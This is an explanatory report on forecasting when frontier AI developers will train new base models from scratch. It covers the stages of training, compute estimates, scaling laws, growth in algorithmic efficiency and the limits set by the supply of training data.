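# Forecasting when an AI developer will train a new frontier model from scratch

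## What it means to train a model from scratch

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable of these systems, known as frontier models. After each release, a company can keep improving the existing model by training it further from its current weights, or it can train a successor from scratch, starting with a new network whose weights are random numbers.

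Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than building on an existing one. Developers rarely say in advance when they will do it, so outsiders who care about the date have to forecast it. A forecast can go wrong from the start because people use "new model" for several different things, and even a single training run can reasonably be dated in more than one way.

### From random weights to a finished product

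Training a model from scratch begins with pretraining, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The developer gives the network random weights and runs a long sequence of text through it. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then measures the prediction error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual text more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained to follow instructions.

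Few companies publish the details of a large training run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report on its reasoning model of the same name, gives an unusually full account. Microsoft AI pretrained the base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers, more than half of them code.

Microsoft AI then mid-trained the model on 3.4 trillion tokens, followed by another 150 billion. It filtered the existing corpus for quality rather than adding new sources, raised the share of science and mathematics from about 21% to 35%, and lengthened the passages the model could handle at once from 16,384 tokens to 262,144. Other developers use the stage differently, and the term is loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to a job description that OpenAI reportedly posted in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025)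 applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the skills that the stage adds, such as coding and reasoning, while another survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), gives equal attention to the training schedule.

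Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. Microsoft AI ran reinforcement learning three times from the same mid-trained weights to get one specialist in science and mathematics, one in agentic coding, and one in helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on the specialists' outputs and finished with a light round of reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Similarly, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

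All these stages act on one set of weights. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes them as a chain in which pretraining starts from random weights, mid-training from the output of pretraining, and post-training from the output of mid-training. The stages differ in their data, training signal and step size. In Microsoft AI's run, the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁴ during pretraining and fell to a tenth of that by the end of the stage. Mid-training started at the lower value and finished at 10⁻⁶, one two-hundredth of the peak. The later stages made small corrections to the structure that pretraining had established.

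### Training compute

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A standard approximation for pretraining is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from simple counting. For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, which gives 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much again, which gives 4 more.

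Many recent models complicate N, because they use a mixture-of-experts design. In such a network some layers consist of many parallel blocks, or experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. MAI-Base-1 has 512 experts in each of these layers and uses 8 per token. It holds 962 billion parameters in total, but any one token passes through only 34.7 billion. The idle experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N in the formula has to be the active parameters:

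C = 6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate of 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations can be checked against Microsoft AI's hardware figures. The run used 8,192 chips, each with a nominal speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieved about 20% of that speed in practice. At that rate, the training would take about 424 hours. Microsoft AI also reports 51 hours of overhead and a "goodput" of 90%, meaning that 90% of the elapsed time went into productive training. Together these imply a run of about 510 hours, 459 of them productive. The two estimates of productive time agree to within a tenth, which is good for a rule that ignores the attention operations that relate tokens to one another. Using the total parameter count in the formula would give a figure 28 times too high, implying a run of sixteen months instead of three weeks.

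The formula also doesn't determine how to split the compute between N and D. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that a given compute budget produces the best model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* notes, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for users. MAI-Base-1 was trained on about 865 tokens per active parameter. Microsoft AI puts the best ratio for its own sparse architecture nearer 100 to 200, so the excess is smaller than a comparison with 20 suggests. A new base model can therefore take more compute to train than its predecessor and still be smaller.

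The 6ND estimate for pretraining also leaves out later stages of training. Mid-training added about 12% to the compute total for MAI-Base-1. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because much of it goes to generating answers. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips were used only to generate answers.

### Log-perplexity, scaling laws and effective compute

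Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy or pretraining loss, is the most direct measure of what a training run produces, whereas compute measures what goes into it. It is the model's average error in predicting text that was absent from its training data. Suppose the model gives the true next token a probability of one half at one position and one quarter at the next. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity. A lower value is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

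OpenAI has published this number for 13 of its base models, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the series for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because the score depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Microsoft AI avoids this problem by reporting error per byte of text when it compares its model with others.

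Scaling laws connect the input to the output. Microsoft AI fits the relation in a common form:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate by training a series of small models. Multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut that part by 11%, and another tenfold increase would cut what remained by 11% again. Developers therefore think about compute in multiples, and a somewhat larger run is seldom worth a restart for its size alone.

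Better methods shift the curve, so a model can reach the same loss with less compute. To measure the shift, Microsoft AI takes the loss that a new design reaches and estimates how much compute the old design would have needed to reach it. The ratio of that compute to what the new design used is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Across the later redesigns of MAI-Base-1, the gain was 1.69. A post in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the usual definition of effective compute as this gain multiplied by training compute. By that definition, the 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the final run was equivalent to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the earlier design.

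Effective compute is a convenient but slightly misleading measure. It assumes that an improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale, and the post cites experiments where this fails. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The word "algorithmic" is also too narrow, since the post's author, writing in a personal capacity and not for Epoch AI as a whole, thinks much of the measured gain may come from better data.

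### Four things called a new model

When a company announces a new model, it may have made it in any of four ways. It may have pretrained the model from random weights. It may have started from an existing base model's weights and continued pretraining on more recent text, which moves the knowledge cutoff forward. It may have distilled the model from a larger one, training it to reproduce the larger model's outputs. Or it may have only given an existing base model new post-training.

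A distilled model can start from random weights, and so meet the literal definition of training from scratch, but it is not what a forecaster of frontier models has in mind. Distillation also takes little compute. The *Gradient Updates* post gives the old example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Developers also use "from scratch" ambiguously. Microsoft AI uses it both for pretraining from random weights and for reinforcement learning that began from a base model with no previous exposure to reasoning traces.

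New post-training can matter as much to users as a new base model does. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, to the log-perplexity of the base model and the release date. With log-perplexity held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress came from something other than better prediction of text. Some of these gains may still come from new base models that predict text no better than old ones, because the regression controls for log-perplexity and not for the weights themselves. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

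Version numbers do not distinguish the four cases, because companies choose them to present a product. For example, Mowshowitz observes that log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, except for GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3, although the version number rose by only 0.1. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same on log-perplexity.

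OpenAI may still have trained a new base model from scratch during the flat stretch, because a new base can match the old one's loss and cost less to run. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer from GPT-4, and a developer can't easily change the tokenizer of a trained network, so GPT-4o more likely came from a new run.

### Start, end and release

A pretraining run has a first day and a last day, and the public sees neither. What the public sees is the release.

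For MAI-Base-1, the first two dates were only about three weeks apart because the model is fairly small. A run with ten times the compute, on the same cluster at the same efficiency, would take about seven months, and developers add chips largely to avoid such long runs. The decision to train comes even earlier, because the run takes preparation. Microsoft AI first trained a ladder of small models to test each design choice, and it trained an earlier base with 23 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. So a developer can complete a large run from scratch as a step towards the model it sells.

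Mid-training, post-training and safety testing follow pretraining, and none of them has a standard length. OpenAI's published series includes an internal model that OpenAI had measured but not released. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plot the other models by release date, so the fall in loss that starts in February 2026 on their chart reflects earlier training, and the chart can't show how much earlier.

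The knowledge cutoff is a poor substitute for any of the three dates. Microsoft AI lists four cutoffs for one model: June 2025 for public code, September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for PDFs from the web and March 2026 for books and journals. We can infer that pretraining started no earlier than the latest cutoff only if the whole corpus was ready on the first day. A forecaster who asks when a developer will "train a new model" has to specify which of the three dates would settle the question. The start is closest to the decision to train, but outsiders can normally date only the release.

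## How fast training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow

A developer that restarts pretraining can usually afford more training compute than it could last time, and it has learned how to get a better model from the same compute. Outsiders can estimate the growth of compute within a fairly narrow range. They are much less sure about the growth of algorithmic efficiency, partly because the figures people quote for it measure different things.

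### The largest training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times the compute Microsoft AI used to pretrain MAI-Base-1.

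A run grows when the developer uses more chips, faster chips or more time. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these, using large runs since 2018:

| Source of growth | Median growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |

More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest, compared by logarithms because the factors multiply. The three medians multiply to 3.6x a year, a little below the 4.2x that Epoch AI gets by fitting total compute directly over the same period. The gap is due to missing data, since the product grew 4.3x a year among models with all three figures.

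Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020 and expects them to reach an economic limit of around nine months in about 2027. If the number and speed of chips kept growing as before, growth in training compute would then slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

Spending on training has grown more slowly than training compute because chips now deliver more performance per dollar. *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023 (36% to 66%). Together, these figures imply that compute grows 5.2x a year, close to the 5x trend. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer that receives a new generation of chips during such a jump can enlarge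 its next training run by much more than the average rate suggests.

### Total compute and the largest run

A developer's total compute is everything it uses for research, training and serving customers. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical capacity behind its compute was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a 17-fold rise in two years. For the end of 2025, it estimates about 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Some of these estimates are loose, and the range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million.

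The growth continued in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put annual growth in compute spending that November at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Computing power grows faster than spending as long as chips keep improving, so OpenAI's 3x is compatible with about 4x growth in computing power.

That 4x is close to the 5x for training runs, but they are separate trends, because a company can quadruple its fleet without quadrupling its largest run. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments, not to final training runs. Training compute can even fall from one model to the next. GPT-5 used less of it in 2025 than GPT-4.5 had, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A company's largest run can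 also grow faster than its fleet if the company moves chips from experiments to that run.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on single training runs of closed models since early 2025, so the trend of 5x growth a year rests mainly on older runs. Extending it from Grok 4's release in July 2025 would give a largest run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but no public figure confirms a run of that size. Data centre growth offers a rough check on the trend. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. If developers used the largest site for runs that also lengthened by 1.4x a year, the compute per run would grow 4.6x a year.

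Growth in training compute will probably slow in the longer run. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would double their share in about two and a half years, and before long they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Growth of 4x or 5x a year is therefore a reasonable assumption when forecasting the next from-scratch training run, but it is shaky for the one after that.

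### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Nobody can read algorithmic efficiency off a meter. One common approach is to collect models from many years and fit an equation in which performance depends on both compute and release date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the simplest version:

C = A·T

Here C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers observe C and T and attribute the remaining growth in C to A, much as economists infer productivity from output not attributable to labour and capital. If C rises 15-fold while T rises fivefold, A must have tripled.

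Epoch AI's standard estimate, drawn from its database of notable models, is that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range, citing a 2024 study. Anson Ho describes a serious weakness in this approach in the Epoch AI newsletter. One of Ho's own papers assumed that efficiency depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

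A more controlled approach is to retrain old recipes and compare them at equal loss, as Microsoft AI did with its own designs. Researchers take a modern network, remove one innovation or replace it with the older method, and train both versions at several sizes. However, only large companies can afford to do this at frontier scale.

The last approach measures how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score falls. Researchers find the first model to reach the score, then look for later models that reached it with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports reductions of between 2x and 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Each trend line rests on a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the slope drastically. Ho mentions lines that imply gains of 30,000x a year. A single comparison can give a more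 plausible figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

A related measure tracks the price of running a model instead of the compute used to train it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year. After correcting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3x a year to better algorithms. This matches Epoch AI's figure for training but doesn't corroborate it, because a distilled model can be very cheap to run even if the model it learned from was expensive to make.

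### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between catching up with an existing model and moving ahead of it. A company that is catching up knows that the target is reachable, can copy published methods and can train on the stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained using its R1 model. On a hard science test, these smaller models matched scores that would otherwise have taken several times more pretraining compute, and on a mathematics test the saving was several orders of magnitude. Across broader sets of tasks, the saving is more likely to be several-fold.

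Training efficiency at a fixed score could easily improve by 10x a year or more while the leading developers gain much less. A leading developer can use its old models to prepare data, but it has no stronger model to imitate, so the fixed-score rate is too high for forecasting when it will train a new model from scratch.

The estimates also cover different things. Ho found published rates from 1.1x to 300x a year, almost all of them for pretraining, and personally guesses 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. That guess also includes better data and post-training, and a developer can apply much of the post-training to a model it already has.

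*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, is much more sceptical. It credits changes to the core learning algorithm with roughly a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding gains from the Transformer and its correct settings. The post also questions a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because some of the gains may belong to hardware. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their nominal speed, adding chips cuts this to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. Counting the engineers' work as a 1.5x algorithmic gain and then multiplying by the growth in compute counts the same improvement twice.

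The post's example shows that the same progress can be divided up in very different ways. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after $73 of training, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. One possible breakdown of this 600x saving is 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from the learning algorithm and 2.5x from engineering optimizations. The split is a guess, but it illustrates that a 600x cost reduction in seven years is compatible with modest progress in the algorithms themselves.

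### Scale dependence

All the annual rates above assume, as effective compute does, that an innovation saves the same fraction of compute in every run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining older designs. An earlier study had estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Removing the main innovations of that period from small models reduced efficiency by less than 10x, and they estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another 10x. At small scale, they could therefore account for less than 100x of the 22,000x.

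Most of the remaining gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run: the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers, and the adoption of the Chinchilla rule, which replaced one that made models too large for their data. The two rules perform about equally at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at frontier scale the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by 10x or more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the total gain at 21,400x if compute grows as it did historically, and at 155x if compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

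These results have limits. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5,000 times more than even the extrapolated figure. The annual rate also depends on the number of years over which the gain is spread. Forethought derives a doubling time of about seven months, or 3.3x a year, whereas Ho gets 2.23x a year from much the same total. Gundlach and colleagues may also have counted too few innovations as scale-dependent. They put the saving from mixture-of-experts designs at a constant 2x, but later work cited by Forethought finds that the saving grows with scale, with estimates of 7x at 10²² FLOP in one case and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in another.

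A rate measured on small models can therefore be too low for a frontier run, but it can also be too high. Forethought cites evidence that filtering out poor data helps small runs but can hurt runs that are large enough. The gains from different innovations can also overlap. In the retraining experiments, one set of changes would have saved 3.5x if their separate gains multiplied, but together they saved only 1.3x.

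Growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency aren't independent. If part of the measured efficiency gain comes from running the same algorithms at larger scale, a slowdown in compute growth would slow efficiency gains too. Multiplying 5x growth in compute by 3x growth in efficiency to get 15x more effective compute a year describes the past fairly well, but the 3x may not hold in a forecast where compute grows by only 2x.

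### Magic's result

Scale dependence makes it hard to judge claims of sudden gains, including a recent one from the coding startup Magic. Its *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports that the company's pretraining recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models, and that it matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth as many operations.

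Magic trained a series of models with between about 10²¹ and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, measured their error per byte on text held out from training, and fitted a scaling law. It used the law to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each open model, and compared that with the 6ND estimate of the open model's training compute. On private code, the ratio of the open model's compute to Magic's was 29x for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 31x for Kimi K2, 47x for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 48x for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On reasoning about mathematics, it ranged from 15x to 127x.

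Magic reported this result itself, for a model it had not yet released. It guarded against some obvious errors by removing test documents that resembled its training data and having another company, Fireworks, check the open models' scores. But Magic deliberately favours software and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so part of its advantage on code reflects what it chose to train on. Two newer models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, would also be stronger comparisons than the open models it used, since Magic says they appear to be 2.5x and 3.3x more efficient than Kimi K2. Dividing the 31x lead on code by those figures leaves about 12x and 9x.

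Equal loss doesn't guarantee an equally good finished model. The Magic model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on code scored 31% on difficult mathematics problems after a short round of reinforcement learning, compared with 65% for DeepSeek's finished model. DeepSeek presumably spent far more on reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't refute the pretraining result. Magic's larger model, with ten times the compute, scored 72%.

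Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones, so it tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and keeps it only if the trend suggests it will help at full scale. By its own measure, Magic's recipe became about 500 times more efficient from late 2024 to September 2026, but the starting recipe was several times less efficient than those of the open models. Much of the gain was catching up, so it would be a mistake to expect the same rate from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

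### How the uncertainty compounds

Small differences in annual growth rates become large over the life of a base model. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the gain after t years is gᵗ. Over 18 months, 2x a year gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8x, while 6x a year gives about 15x. The table also includes the slower and faster rates discussed above. Its last column multiplies each efficiency gain by 11x, the growth in compute over 18 months at 5x a year.

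| Efficiency growth a year | Gain after 18 months | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.5x | 17x |
| 2x | 2.8x | 32x |
| 3x | 5.2x | 58x |
| 6x | 15x | 160x |
| 10x | 32x | 350x |

Growth in training compute is less uncertain than growth in algorithmic efficiency, but the uncertainty still matters. Over 18 months, compute grows 8x at a rate of 4x a year and 15x at a rate of 6x a year. Across the central ranges for compute and efficiency growth, effective compute could rise by about 23x to 216x in that time. The errors in the two estimates may well go in the same direction, because efficiency gains depend on scale.

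Most of these rates also come from data that predate the 2026 fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, so the current pace could be faster than any long-run average. Even if the range of 2x to 6x a year still holds, it implies very different dates. A developer that trained a new model from scratch each time its methods became ten times more efficient would wait about 40 months between models at 2x a year, 25 months at 3x and 15 months at 6x.

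## How training data affects the choice

Algorithmic efficiency improves partly through better architectures and partly through better training data. A developer can train an existing model further on better data, but it usually can't give that model a new architecture. Data also affects the decision because an existing model's knowledge goes out of date, and because a larger new model needs more text than its predecessor, and that text may be hard to find.

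### Better data or better networks

An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the two sources of progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, two researchers picked a representative open recipe for building and training a model and a representative public text collection. For 2019 they used GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. For 2025 they used OLMo 2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered corpus.

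The researchers trained small models from scratch with combinations of these recipes and corpora, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because log-perplexity would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different kinds of text. They then estimated how much less compute each newer recipe or corpus needed to reach the same score.

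Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12.0x more efficient at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and changes to the model recipe made it 3.7x more efficient. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the progress. The two gains overlapped, so the 2025 recipe and corpus together improved efficiency by about 15x over the six years (1.57x a year), not the 44x that multiplying them would give. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus, trained at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, separate contributions from recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores. New data mostly helped old designs as much as new ones, which is encouraging for a developer that wants to keep an old model.

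These results may not carry over to frontier models. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and many changes to networks help only at large scale or serve to keep large runs stable. The experiment also left out better tokenizers, more efficient inference and synthetic data. Its benchmarks favour some kinds of text. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, patents and code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because little of the Pile resembles the plain English questions in OLMES. The corpora might have ranked differently on a harder coding test.

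Large models may also be less sensitive to poor data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text if they trained for long enough. For a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, the paper estimates that filtering would stop helping at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. So better filtering should still help the next few generations of frontier models, though probably less than it helps tiny ones.

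If most progress comes from data, the case for a restart is weaker. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and two thirds of that growth, measured in logarithms, comes from data. If an existing model could use all of the data gains and none of the others, a new model's advantage would grow only 1.44x a year. That advantage would take about six years to reach tenfold, compared with 25 months if the existing model could use none of the gains. This is an extreme case, since an existing model benefits from better data only to the extent that the developer pays to train it on more tokens.

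### Data seen early and data seen late

That calculation also assumes that data is equally useful at any stage of training, but some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each. One version was trained only on general text. For the other three, question-and-answer data rich in reasoning made up 20% of the mixture. After the same fine-tuning on high-quality reasoning examples, those three averaged between 37% and 51% on a range of tests. The general version reached 34% even with twice as much fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the general version scored 38%, compared with 57% for the best of the others.

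The comparison puts the version that started on reasoning data late at a disadvantage, because the experiment didn't try giving the finished general model the roughly 200 billion tokens of reasoning data that the other version received in pretraining. A developer that kept its old model could add that much during mid-training, and Akter and colleagues cite other work that found substantial gains from this.

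*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) comes closer to testing timing alone, using abstract data alongside natural language. The abstract data helped most when it came first and less when it came in the middle. When it came last, it did not improve question answering on average. The experiments were small, however, and *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests that some effects of order fade as models get larger. It compared random order with three orders based on the difficulty of the language, and the differences in training stability narrowed in larger models.

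Sometimes a developer can also correct for poorly ordered training data later. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) briefly continued pretraining Gemma 2, a finished 9-billion-parameter model, on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. The model's accuracy on questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. It then learned new updates in 1.8x fewer steps than a copy trained on the same records in random order.

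None of these experiments compared adding equal amounts of data early and late in training at close to frontier scale. If early data has a lasting effect, that effect matters most when a developer acquires a large amount of a new kind of data, such as long worked solutions that didn't exist when it trained the old model. The effect matters much less when the developer has only cleaned up its web data.

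### Outdated knowledge

A model has little information about events after its developer collected the training data. Retraining from scratch solves this, but continued pretraining solves most of it with less compute. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text from 2013 to 2024, one month at a time, mixing in older text to limit forgetting. Across all the months, it predicted text nearly as well as a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6x less compute. Repeating old text helped on general web pages but hurt on fast-changing software such as PyTorch.

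Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models with between 6 billion and 40 billion tokens of newer web pages. Five of the six got better at questions about news from after their original cutoff, and average accuracy on thirteen general tests barely changed. Llama models, most of which had seen far more text for their size, generally learned less than the others. This is only a correlation across a few model families, but it suggests that small models trained on huge amounts of text may be harder to update.

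Outdated knowledge alone is therefore a weak reason to train a new model from scratch, though a developer that does so for other reasons also gets a model with current knowledge.

### How much text a larger run needs

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the world's public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and the benefit of using text more than once. The paper projects that developers will exhaust this supply between 2026 and 2032. According to Epoch AI, language training sets have grown 3.7x a year. At that rate, a developer that used 30 trillion tokens in 2026, as Microsoft AI did, would need 300 trillion about 21 months later.

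Other estimates depend on what counts as usable data. The filtered corpus that Mohri and colleagues discuss keeps only 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its pool. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* includes images, video and audio, and estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, forecasts that finding enough data will be difficult but that synthetic and multimodal data should suffice.

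The formula C = 6ND shows how soon a run would reach these limits. If r is the number of training tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and

D = √(rC/6)

The table gives the training tokens needed at three ratios of tokens per parameter: 20, the Chinchilla ratio; 150, which is in the middle of the range Microsoft AI prefers for its design; and 600, which Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4.

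| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 150 tokens per parameter | 600 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (as much as Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 112 trillion | 224 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 354 trillion | 707 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 1,118 trillion | 2,236 trillion |

With 300 trillion tokens, a developer could train a model with more than ten times Grok 4's compute at the Chinchilla ratio, but not at 150 tokens per parameter. It could still use the extra compute by training a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter. That model would cost more to run, so a shortage of text would make a larger restart more expensive well before it made one pointless.

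### Repeated and synthetic text

A developer short of text can also train on the same text more than once. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text. On the second pass through a corpus, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300. Too many passes can make a model worse, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), where models with 300 million parameters eventually began to overfit a corpus of 200 million tokens and their loss rose.

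Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) are less hopeful, finding in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that repetition loses value as the model grows and as fresh text per parameter increases. By their extrapolation, even four passes are worthwhile only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio. Chai and Xiong attribute part of the disagreement to how Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeated token, using a fitted curve where small errors have large effects. Experiments on models with at most a few billion parameters can't settle the question for frontier models.

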